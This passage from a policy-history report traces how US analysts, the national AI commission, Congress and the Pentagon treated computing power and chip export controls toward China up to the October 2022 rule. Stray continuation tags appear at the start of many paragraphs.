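| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The last three were TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel, though Intel had not yet reached 5 nm. The Chinese company at 16 nm was SMIC, which had just begun making small numbers of 14 nm chips. State subsidies had equaled more than 40 percent of SMIC's revenue, compared with 1 to 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

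All these factories depend on an even smaller group of toolmakers. Equipment can account for 80 percent of the cost of building a factory. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold more than 90 percent of that equipment, while China made about 2 percent.

The hardest tool to replace is the lithography machine, which uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Only two companies, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, sold machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below. The newest generations of chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer patterns because it has a much shorter wavelength. Only ASML made EUV machines, and the Dutch government had recently declined to renew ASML's license to ship one to China.

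CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, which Khan wrote in December 2019, ranked lithography as the main chokepoint. It predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. That forecast has three years left, but it looks right so far. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that China still depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography and makes AI chips very inefficiently on older tools.

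### Why Washington needed its allies

The most important chokepoint was in the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States could not close it alone. American companies were strong in other tools, such as those that deposit and etch thin layers of material, but Japanese companies made those too.

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, February 2020) proposed ten projects for the United States and its allies. Tarun Chhabra, one of the five authors, later worked on technology policy at the White House. Most of the projects had nothing to do with chips. They included sharing weather data, funding research on privacy and setting standards for safe AI, all meant to counter the spread of digital surveillance from China and Russia.

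The third project, "Exploit hardware chokepoints," recommended joint export controls that would keep China dependent on imported AI chips. China was spending more than $260 billion a year on foreign chips, one and a half times what it spent on imported oil. The United States would work with the Netherlands and Japan on lithography, and with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling finished chips.

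This would be difficult because the countries whose cooperation Washington most needed had the most business to lose. According to figures Imbrie and colleagues collected, China bought 48 percent of Taiwan's chip exports and 52 percent of South Korea's.

Khan and Flynn thought the cost to toolmakers would be small. They reasoned that the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made, so if factories closed in China, others would open in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States and buy tools there. ASML's chief executive had said much the same about the canceled Chinese order. This is plausible in the long run, but a company that loses a large customer may still lose money in the short run. The argument also depends on every toolmaking country joining in, since otherwise companies in one country would take the sales that companies in another gave up.

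### The argument spreads

Researchers elsewhere were reaching similar conclusions. Ernst drew on fieldwork with Tsinghua University in Beijing for *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2020), which listed the same ingredients for success in AI: data, algorithms and specialized chips. In April 2020, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* urged democracies to rethink their exports of advanced technology, using chips as its example.

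In August, Buchanan made the idea easy to remember in his triad paper for CSET, which reduced modern AI to one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." An official who knew nothing else about AI could use it to ask which of the three ingredients an adversary lacked. Buchanan gave his own answer in *Foreign Affairs*, calling advanced computing power "a powerful point of leverage between nations."

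### Dependence or denial

The United States could use its leverage either to keep China dependent, by selling it chips but not the tools to make them, or to deny it advanced chips as well.

The CSET analysts of 2020 wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to refuse to sell China lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below. They estimated that, as China's existing machines wore out, its share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent, or from 3 percent to 0.2 percent if advanced chips were given more weight. But they thought democracies should keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes, though not to its military or surveillance agencies. Chinese companies would then have less reason to buy from local factories, and Washington could still threaten to cut off the supply.

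Flynn thought it was crucial to restrict chipmaking tools before chips. If the United States restricted chips first, China would use imported tools to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions would soon be useless. Restricting tools first would let the United States decide about chips later.

This strategy's weakness is that the seller has to know how the buyer uses the chips. A chipmaker can count the chips it ships, but it can't tell whether a commercial data center is training a translation program or a model for the army. Even counting chips has proved harder than the 2020 papers suggested. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022, and an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

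The argument for keeping China dependent on foreign chips also relies on the assumption that continued sales would weaken its desire to make its own. That desire was already strong. According to Khan and Flynn, the Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years and hoped to be independent of foreign chips by 2030.

Denial avoids both problems, but it is expensive and leaves Chinese customers only local chips or smuggled foreign ones. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China, because American companies would lose sales and China would eventually learn to make the chips anyway. ITIF made the same complaint in 2025, when new restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip cost the company $5.5 billion. In an earlier report, ITIF (2020) had supported controls coordinated among chipmaking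 countries but opposed the United States acting alone.

The choice between the two strategies depends partly on the scaling argument. Someone who accepts it will be reluctant to sell China advanced chips, since every sale adds to China's compute. Feith (2026) argued for denial on roughly these grounds in Senate testimony that June, calling compute the likely "decisive factor" in the competition. Someone who mainly wants to influence particular weapons and surveillance programs may prefer to keep selling and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve. The CSET papers of 2020 are closer to this second position, since they recommended policies that would have let Chinese companies keep buying the chips they needed to train large models.

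The two strategies agree on chipmaking tools, but the policy that followed was weaker than Khan and Flynn had wanted. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that the controls on EUV machines succeeded, but that the 2022 rules let China acquire older immersion lithography machines and adapt them to make more advanced chips. The 45 nm threshold would probably have covered many of those machines.

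### Could training compute keep growing?

In January 2022 two other CSET researchers, both of whom had worked on its GPT-3 experiments, challenged the idea that computing power would continue to drive progress. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long anyone could sustain the trend OpenAI had measured in 2018, in which the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months.

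They started with the price. At Google's rates for renting its AI chips, one petaflop/s-day of training cost about $450, which put GPT-3 at roughly $1.65 million. They deliberately kept this estimate low, and thought $4.6 million was probably closer. The trend line called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021:

1,000,000 × $450 = $450 million

A company could pay that, but the cost would then double every 3.4 months. By Lohn and Musser's figures it would pass the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. To find when it would pass the entire US economy, assume a GDP of about $26 trillion in 2026:

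$26 trillion / $450 million ≈ 58,000 ≈ 2^15.8

15.8 doublings × 3.4 months ≈ 54 months

That gives June 2026. Cheaper computing would delay that date only slightly, to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year, each of which lasted three years and could perform at most 0.163 petaflop/s. All of them together, running for their whole lives on one model, would provide:

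3 × 35 million × 0.163 × 1,095 days ≈ 19 billion petaflop/s-days

The trend line reached that total in December 2025. Even if there were ten times as many chips as estimated, it would get there only a year later.

They also described the engineering problem of splitting up models too large to fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, occupied 280 GPUs. The chips must constantly pass results to one another, and with enough chips this communication becomes a bottleneck. Some experts doubted that developers could spread such models over many more chips than they already used.

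Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. (The shortfall looks far larger when measured from AlphaGo Zero, which was well above the trend line.) They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications, so they advised the government to train and attract talented researchers, including through more visas, instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on compute.

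### What happened by 2026

The paper was right that the trend in training compute would not last. In June 2026, no model cost as much as the US GDP to train, and none had used every AI chip in the world for three years.

But a trend can break and still leave room for enormous growth. A doubling every 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year. Suppose that after GPT-3 the largest runs grew only fourfold a year. After six years they would be about 4,000 times as large:

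3,640 × 4^6 ≈ 15 million petaflop/s-days

At $450 each, that comes to about $6.7 billion, or half the cost of finding the Higgs boson. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that the broken trend is weak evidence about whether compute will keep mattering. Lohn and Musser themselves estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, only about 0.2 percent of the annual supply.

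Their practical conclusion has held up less well than their arithmetic. Companies improved their algorithms but did not turn away from compute. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) reported that American AI companies "can't get enough" chips. The shortage that Lohn and Musser expected did arrive, but because developers kept buying chips. The traffic jams between chips also proved manageable. An Epoch AI analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40 percent of the past decade's growth in training compute to using more chips, 33 percent to longer training and 27 percent to better chips.

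Their paper did not discuss export controls, but if talent and algorithms were about to matter more than compute, restricting chips would give Washington less influence than Buchanan and Khan supposed. CSET's later *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, which drew on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, said that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever" many policymakers wanted, and that talent was probably a bigger constraint for most researchers. That is believable, but most researchers do not train the largest models, so a lack of chips could matter little to the typical researcher and still determine which companies can build the most capable systems.

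So CSET had no single position on scaling. An official who read its work in early 2022 would have found good arguments on both sides.

### Did one foundation shape the policy?

After the chip rule of October 2022, critics on the political left argued that longtermists had helped push the United States into a new cold war with China. Longtermists believe that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do, and some see advanced AI as a leading threat to it. The critics pointed out that Matheny and Flynn had both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center of longtermist research, and that Matheny and Khan had gone from CSET to the White House.

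Open Philanthropy cited concerns about advanced AI as its reason for the CSET grant, and its later grants brought the total to more than $100 million. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, March 2021), an Oxford review of the tools that the US government could use to shape AI. *AI Policy Levers* thanks Matheny, Flynn and Toner for their comments, along with Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. These acknowledgments show that people knew and read one another, but not who persuaded whom.

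The best reply is that the published case relied on ordinary security concerns. Khan and Flynn wrote about hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and surveillance. Neither their paper nor Matheny's letter mentions AGI or human extinction, and an official who had never heard of longtermism could have agreed with every recommendation. Ernst and ITIF made parts of the same argument from outside CSET. CNAS is a less independent source, since Open Philanthropy had paid to publicize one of its earlier reports on technological risk.

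Someone who was privately worried about AGI might well have talked about missiles to win over the Commerce Department, and public documents can't rule this out. But Khan and Flynn recommended selling China the chips, which is strange if the hidden purpose was to stop it from building very large models.

Open Philanthropy's grant probably mattered most because it paid for people. In 2019 few analysts understood both machine learning and the chip industry, and the money let Matheny hire several of them and give them time to work out a detailed proposal. Some of them later went into government, and preparing people for that was one of the center's stated goals. Still, a private foundation had helped decide which experts would be available when officials wanted advice about chips.

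## How far did the AI commission, Congress and the Pentagon take scaling into account?

Unlike the CSET researchers who published papers about chips, Congress and the Pentagon could spend public money and give orders. From 2019, a commission of prominent technologists advised them. Its reports are probably the best record of what well-connected people wanted the government to do about AI before ChatGPT.

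### Who sat on the commission

The law that created the commission, NSCAI, gave it a long list of subjects to examine. NSCAI's *Preface* summarizes the list, which includes competitiveness, research investment, workforce training, ethics and the risks of military use. The summary has a separate item for data standards and data sharing but none for computing power, though the commissioners could have discussed computing power under "the future evolution of AI."

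Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, who had led the Third Offset Strategy, was vice chair. The other members included Jason Matheny of CSET, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, were also members. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the final report to two House subcommittees in March 2021. Their *Joint Written Testimony* described the members as a diverse group of technologists, executives and academics.

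Jassy, Catz, Horvitz and Moore all worked for companies that sold cloud computing. They were well placed to know what it cost to train a large model, and their employers stood to gain if the government bought more computing power. It is a little surprising, then, that the commission asked for so little of it.

Timing may partly explain this. The commissioners started work in the spring of 2019 and had published two reports by the end of the year. Their November 2019 interim report included a discussion titled "Beyond Deep Learning." GPT-3 came out six months later, when they had probably settled many of their views.

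### GPT-3 in the footnotes

The commissioners noticed GPT-3. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) cites OpenAI's GPT-3 paper twice, though neither passage names GPT-3 in the main text. In the first, which cites the paper in a footnote, the commissioners wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted software whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose." The second is a table of current uses of AI, where the paper is cited as an example of software that could answer questions, write from context and turn verbal descriptions into code. The final report keeps the first passage, in its chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context*.

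The commissioners cited GPT-3 as evidence that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult." Someone who accepted the scaling argument would have drawn nearly the opposite lesson, because GPT-3's loss was one of the few things in AI that researchers had predicted fairly well. The commissioners did expect progress to continue, with "no AI slowdown in sight," but they based this on growing investment and research spending and did not mention the scaling law.

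Another footnote in the same chapter shows that they had not fully taken GPT-3 into account. It lists limitations of modern machine learning, including that systems are trained for narrow tasks, don't generalize to related problems, and need large amounts of labeled data. This described Project Maven's detectors well, but not GPT-3, which the chapter cites two footnotes later.

In the draft's chapter on threats, the commissioners came closer to treating language models as a security problem, though they did not discuss bigger models. They warned that AI could write original text for propaganda, and that an adversary could send "a million individualized messages" instead of one message to a million people. CSET's researchers were testing GPT-3 for much the same purpose. But the commissioners put at least as much emphasis on the personal data an adversary would need to tailor the messages.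 They recommended a 24-hour center to counter foreign disinformation, and contests to improve the detection of fakes.

### Computing power and the commission's theory of advantage

The commissioners described AI as a stack of six things a country needs: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. They called talent "the most essential requirement" because people create and manage everything else, and they put data next. They said hardware supplies the computing power to analyze growing pools of data and run applications, but did not say that more computing power would make a model more capable.

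The commissioners knew that advanced AI was expensive, and their draft says the newest deep learning methods often require vast amounts of data, computing power and specialized knowledge. But they added that AI would not belong only to "big states and big tech," because free software, cheap cloud computing and methods that needed less data were spreading it around the world. They expected many national security applications to need only modest resources and ordinary hardware.

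This was a reasonable belief about cheap drones, deepfakes and hacking tools. It is also compatible with the scaling argument, since good tools can become widely available while the best models get too expensive for all but a few companies. But a government worried about the spread of cheap AI needs defenses against many small attackers, while one that accepts the scaling argument also needs to know who has the largest computers.

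The commissioners had a different theory of how one country might pull ahead. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and products, which attract more users, until only a few companies dominate. They feared that Chinese companies would win this competition abroad and give Beijing data and leverage. Their account also includes computing, talent and commercialization, but users and data drive the cycle. The theory fits social media platforms and search engines well but fits GPT-3 badly, since OpenAI trained it mostly on text from the internet and had no large base of users.

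The commissioners cared about adopting AI at least as much as inventing it. They wrote that employing AI "is a slog even after the science is settled," and that many of the most important effects would come from existing algorithms, some more than ten years old. Of the 16 chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, two are about talent, several more cover how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt and test AI, one is about chips, and none is about large models. In the executive summary, NSCAI called the shortage of talent the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready by 2025."

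### How the commission treated general AI

The commissioners were more open to AGI than JASON had been in 2017, but they did not expect it soon. According to a short passage in the draft, "more general" AI would have enormous effects on the economy, society and security, but the breakthroughs it required were "decades away and in no way guaranteed." The commissioners still thought the United States should study such AI and work toward it.

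The commissioners thought AI in 2021 had "narrow and deep competencies" but lacked people's ability to learn without labeled examples, carry skills from one task to another, and draw on a great deal of common sense. Some researchers expected a specific breakthrough, and others expected gradual progress on several skills. The commissioners did not mention a third possibility, which OpenAI was already testing, that a larger network might acquire many of these abilities together.

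NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan that accompanied the final report's chapter on research, lists 11 priorities for federal funding, and training larger models is not among them. The priorities include testing, privacy, teamwork between people and machines, and combinations of neural networks with older methods. The last, "Toward more general AI", covers subjects such as common sense, causal reasoning and learning without supervision.

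The main chapter, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, goes further and treats the popularity of machine learning as a weakness. The commissioners complained that companies were "concentrating heavily in one discipline" and that this was narrowing the foundation of American AI. A researcher who believed in scaling would have thought the companies were right to concentrate.

This does not prove that the commissioners rejected the scaling argument. They said that public money should go to areas private investors might neglect, and Google was already training neural networks without it. Governments also have good reason to fund alternatives in case the most popular method stops working. But even if the commissioners only wanted to fill gaps, they could still have included a paragraph on what would happen if that method kept working.

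### What the commission wanted to buy

The commission asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The starting point was about $1 billion, so this meant five doublings:

$1 billion × 2^5 = $32 billion

That would have brought AI funding close to funding for biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health received $41 billion in 2020. The request included a detailed list of proposed spending, so its priorities can be compared in dollars.

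| Proposal | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| All civilian AI research | $32 billion by 2026 |
| A new National Technology Foundation, covering AI and seven other fields | $20 billion at full size |
| Awards for research teams | $250 million by the fifth year |
| Thirty more AI research institutes | $200 million for three years |
| Awards for up to 100 leading researchers | About $125 million at its peak |
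| A public computing resource for researchers | $30 million at first |
| Scientific datasets at the Energy Department | $25 million |
| An open network of general knowledge for AI developers | $25 million |

The $30 million for public computing is less than 0.1 percent of $32 billion. Some of the other research money would also have paid for computers, and the commission expected companies to contribute and the public computing resource to grow. Still, the commissioners wanted to spend about four times as much on 100 talented researchers as on public computing.

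The price of GPT-3 gives an idea of what $30 million could buy. Lohn and Musser's low estimate was $450 for one petaflop/s-day:

$30 million / $450 ≈ 67,000 petaflop/s-days

67,000 / 3,640 ≈ 18 models the size of GPT-3

With their more realistic estimate of $4.6 million per model, the number falls to six or seven. The money also had to pay for staff and data, and researchers across the country would have shared what was left. A share would have helped a graduate student run experiments, but a university that wanted to train a model much larger than GPT-3 would have needed other funding.

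Congress fell far short of the larger target. Civilian agencies spent about $1.7 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2022, when the commission had recommended $2 billion. The commission had recommended $4 billion for 2023, but the White House requested only a little more than the agencies had spent in 2022.

### Two generations ahead in chips

The commission took chips more seriously than computing for researchers. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to have several sources of them on American soil. It worried mainly about supply, because a war or blockade in Asia could cut off the chips that American weapons and companies depended on. The draft cites a Pentagon estimate that by 2022 only 8 percent of chip manufacturing would be in the United States, down from 40 percent in the 1990s.

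The commission also recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate their controls on chipmaking equipment, as Matheny and his CSET colleagues had already proposed. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express, reports that under the proposal, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would each adopt a policy of "presumptive denial." Officials would reject applications to sell China advanced tools unless there was a good reason to approve them. The commission also wanted to make official a long-standing practice of trying to keep China's chip industry two generations behind.

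This recommendation comes closest to what a believer in scaling would have wanted. But a lead of two generations is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose that each generation doubles the compute that a dollar buys. A Chinese developer with chips two generations old would then get a quarter as much compute for the same money, and under the 2020 scaling law its model would have a loss about 7 percent higher:

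4^0.050 ≈ 1.07

The developer could also catch up by spending four times as much. A two-generation lead matters more if the country that is behind also can't make enough chips, which was a likely result of restricting its access to chipmaking equipment. But the commission's reasons for the target were industrial and military. "Two generations" came from existing export policy, and nobody seems to have worked out what it would mean for training large models.

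### Congress and the Manhattan Project

In September 2020, four months after GPT-3, a bipartisan group of House members led by Seth Moulton and Jim Banks published the most dramatic congressional statement about AI of the period. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) called for the United States to win the AI race "using the Manhattan Project as a model" (quoted in NGAUS, *House Report Focuses on China, Russia Threat*).

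The comparison suggests that these members had accepted something like the scaling argument. The wartime atomic program spent heavily on a few enormous plants because the physicists knew that only such plants could produce the scarce material a bomb required. Someone who thought powerful AI required scarce chips might well have proposed a similar program to build giant computers.

The task force used "Manhattan Project" to mean that the effort should be large and urgent. Medill National Security Zone's *U.S. must prioritize AI in race to defend against Russia, China* explains that the House set up the task force in October 2019 to study how the Pentagon could keep its technological edge, and that it also covered biotechnology, quantum computing, space and cyberwar. One of its main proposals on AI was that the Pentagon should consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before funding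 any major weapons program. It also wanted the United States to lead the negotiation of a global treaty on AI. These proposals concern what the military buys and how countries use AI.

### A public computer for researchers

Congress did more about computing power in the National AI Initiative Act of January 2021. Following a recommendation from the commission, the law ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics and students access to computers, data and technical help.

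The commissioners argued for the resource because the most advanced work required more computing power than most people could afford, a fact that scaling researchers also emphasized. They called this the "compute divide" and dated it to the growth of deep learning after 2012. Large technology companies and elite universities could keep up, but other universities could not. The commissioners worried that universities would train fewer researchers, small companies would struggle to compete, and the companies with the computers would decide what everyone else studied.

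Later officials gave similar reasons. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) added that unequal access limited the range of people and ideas in the field, which contributed to bias in AI systems. According to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), AI was advancing quickly, but researchers outside well-funded organizations often could not take part.

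These are good reasons to buy computers for universities, but a believer in scaling would give different reasons for a national computing program, such as training the most capable models or keeping up with China. The resource's supporters saw that compute was becoming a barrier, but they were more interested in who was shut out than in what people with enough compute would be able to build.

The project also moved slowly. According to the National Science Foundation, the task force started work in June 2021 and published its final report in January 2023. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That is about $430 million a year, or 14 times what the commission had suggested two years earlier.

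A smaller pilot began in January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* credits the pilot with helping researchers and students across the country use advanced AI resources. But its first users came three years after the law. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year during that time, they ended up 64 times as large.

### What the Pentagon meant by scale

The Pentagon published a summary of its AI strategy on February 12, 2019. Two days later OpenAI announced GPT-2. Ben Buchanan later concluded from its successor, GPT-3, that scale mattered.

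The strategy uses the word "scale" often, but it means spreading AI through the department by taking a tool that worked in one unit and giving it to many others. To make this easier, defense officials planned a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable software, technical standards and cloud services. It included computing power as a service that many small projects would share. Their other goals were to apply AI to important missions, train a workforce, work with companies and allies, and lead in military ethics and AI safety.

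This suited the Pentagon's projects. JAIC, which was in charge of carrying out the strategy, started with two of them under Jack Shanahan, the former director of Maven.

The first tried to predict when parts of H-60 helicopters, such as the Army's Black Hawk, would fail. The military normally replaces parts on a fixed schedule or after they break. JAIC's software looked for patterns in maintenance records and sensor readings that tended to come before a failure, so that mechanics could replace an engine part before it stranded a crew. The second used computer vision to trace the edge of a wildfire in video from aircraft. Firefighters often worked from maps that were hours old, and faster updates could help them decide where to go.

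Both projects were useful and unlikely to provoke another protest like the one at Google. JAIC later added work on cyber defense, health and combat operations, and in 2020 it built a tool to predict supply shortages during the pandemic. Like Maven's detectors, the helicopter and wildfire models depended more on good data than on enormous computing power.

Defense officials also had trouble getting ordinary amounts of computing. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019 for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon challenged the decision in court. Officials canceled the contract in July 2021 and did not award its replacement until December 2022, more than three years after choosing Microsoft. Given such delays in buying standard cloud services, the Pentagon was unlikely to assemble one of the world's largest AI clusters.

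### The AI budget from 2019 to 2022

JAIC had about $90 million in fiscal year 2019. For the next three years the Pentagon also published a total for its unclassified AI requests:

| Fiscal year | AI request |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million |
| 2021 | $841 million |
| 2022 | $874 million |

The totals depend on what officials chose to count as AI, so small changes from year to year do not mean much. But the totals show no sign of a surge after GPT-3. The 2022 request, which officials sent to Congress a year after OpenAI published the model, was lower than the 2020 request.

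It is impossible to say exactly what share went to large models, because the Pentagon sorted its spending by program and had more than 600 AI projects. The biggest pieces still give a fairly clear answer. For 2020 it requested about $208 million in research money for JAIC and $221 million for Maven:

($208 million + $221 million) / $927 million ≈ 46 percent

Nearly half of the request was therefore for two organizations that mostly built narrow tools. Much of the rest was for research at DARPA and the military services. Some of that research concerned language, such as DARPA's Semantic Forensics program, which looked for ways to detect text and images that machines had generated or altered. No major unclassified program aimed to train a general model on the scale of GPT-3, so probably almost none of the money was for that purpose.

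The Pentagon could have afforded to train several models like GPT-3. Even at $4.6 million, training GPT-3 would have taken about half of 1 percent of the Pentagon's 2020 AI request. But defense officials would also have needed engineers who knew how to train such a model, and somebody with authority who thought it was worth doing.

### What would a government convinced of scaling have done?

Official documents can leave out what people believe, so the government's actions are also useful evidence. If the government had become convinced in the summer of 2020 that more computing power would keep producing more capable AI, then by the end of 2022 it would probably have tried to secure enough computers at home, prepared the power supply for them, protected the laboratories that trained the best models, and required those laboratories to report their largest training runs.

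**Computers.** The government already owned one that could have trained GPT-3. Summit, which the Energy Department opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2018, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s, the same kind of chip that OpenAI used. Each could in theory perform 125 trillion of the low-precision operations used in AI every second. Assume that a training run achieved a quarter of that speed:

27,648 × 0.125 petaflop/s × 0.25 ≈ 864 petaflop/s

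3,640 petaflop/s-days / 864 petaflop/s ≈ 4.2 days

It would have taken longer in practice, since the engineers would have had to write and debug the software. But the government clearly had enough hardware. It put Summit to good use by dividing the machine's time among scientists who studied subjects such as the climate, new materials and, in 2020, the coronavirus. If the government had been convinced of scaling, it would at least have considered using Summit for a few weeks to train a very large language model, and it would have been planning a much bigger computer for such training.

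Congress did fund domestic chip production, as the commission had urged, providing $52.7 billion in August 2022, mostly for new factories and research. This is the period's best example of the government spending the kind of sum a believer in scaling would have wanted. But supporters of the law talked mainly about jobs, China, the danger of relying on Taiwan, and a shortage that had stopped production at car factories, concerns that would have justified the spending even if neural networks had stopped improving.

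**Power.** In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 GPUs. If each used about 300 watts, they needed 3 megawatts, not counting the other equipment and the cooling. Now imagine a training run a thousand times as large, taking the same amount of time on chips ten times as efficient:

3 megawatts × 1,000 / 10 = 300 megawatts

That is about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so anyone who expected such a run by the late 2020s had a reason to start early. The commission discussed energy, but as a technology that AI might improve and a field where the United States should compete. The White House first ordered agencies to offer federal land for large AI data centers and their power supply in January 2025.

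**Security.** GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. If the most computing power produces the best model, stealing that model would be the cheapest way for a rival to catch up. The commission worried a great deal about Chinese theft, but its proposals covered patents, foreign investment, visas and the security of university research. The White House first obtained public promises to protect unreleased model parameters in July 2023, when seven companies made them voluntarily.

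Before 2023 no federal rule required a company to tell the government that it was training a very large model. Officials could learn about GPT-3 from OpenAI's public paper, but they could not count on the next company to publish one.

On all four counts, the government had done little or nothing by the end of 2022 that clearly depended on the scaling argument. The one plausible exception is the export restrictions of October 2022, which applied to China's computers rather than America's.

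The test is harsh because it is easy to draw up such a list after seeing how AI developed. Officials in 2021 were also dealing with a pandemic, and new programs often take years to get through Congress. Someone who accepted the scaling argument might still have decided that American companies were far enough ahead to need no help, or that a public program would alarm China. So the lack of action is much better evidence about the institutions than about individual officials. The inaction on security and reporting is harder to excuse, since both would have cost little.

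### What changed in 2023

On August 10, 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima to study generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The group was to find out where the military could use these models, where they would be too risky, and which offices were already trying them. Defense officials could have asked the same questions about GPT-3 in 2020. By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon was signing contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, more than twice what JAIC had received in 2019.

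The clearest official endorsement of compute as a measure of AI came on October 30, 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests and the steps they took to protect its parameters. That was far above GPT-3:

10^26 / (3.14 × 10^23) ≈ 318

The model threshold was above any model publicly known at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation. Companies also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full speed to reach the model threshold, or about a month at 40 percent of full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

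A rule like this makes little sense unless officials think compute predicts what a model can do. An earlier president could legally have written one, since Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Ben Buchanan, by then the White House special adviser on AI, helped prepare the order about three years after GPT-3 had helped convince him that computing power mattered.

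## How was the October 2022 chip rule made, and what did it restrict?

BIS issued the chip rule on October 7, 2022, after almost two years of planning in the White House. The idea came largely from the analysts who had picked computing power as the point of leverage over China. The first Trump administration had developed the legal method while trying to cut off the Chinese company Huawei.

### What officials learned from Huawei

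In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, a major maker of telecommunications equipment, to its Entity List. Companies need a license to supply anyone on this list with American goods or technology. Trump's officials expected the listing to do Huawei serious damage, but many of its suppliers kept selling to it, arguing that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports. Greg Allen, who wrote the Pentagon's 2020 guide to AI, told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience" for the administration.

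In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC made Huawei's best chips in Taiwan without their ever passing through the United States. But TSMC's factories depended on American tools, so the Commerce Department could now require TSMC to get a license before selling to Huawei. This worked much better. Allen wrote in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the rule devastated Huawei's chip-design company and forced it out of the market for several years.

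Trump's officials also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, sees his work as a continuation of theirs. In the 2026 Wire China interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he credits Trump's deputy national security adviser, Matt Pottinger, and his colleagues with stopping sales of the machines.

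The rule built on the Trump administration's controls, but those had targeted particular companies and one kind of machine. A restriction on one company does not cover its competitors or stop a shell company from buying on its behalf. In an example Allen gives, the Obama administration stopped Intel in 2015 from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university got them through shell companies and used them in new supercomputers.

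### The new technology staff

Tarun Chhabra was senior director of a new directorate for technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council. Jason Matheny, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan also moved from CSET to jobs at the NSC or the White House science office. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the AI commission, joined them. McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts had found a chokepoint, and that Trump's officials had shown they had "the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off."

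The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that the group had instructions to start work on chipmaking equipment as early as Biden's presidential transition. The group later extended the plan to AI chips. Carrick Flynn had recommended the same sequence in 2020. Much of this history comes from anonymous people describing a policy they had worked on, and they had some reason to make it sound well planned. But it fits what several of them had published under their own names before they joined the government.

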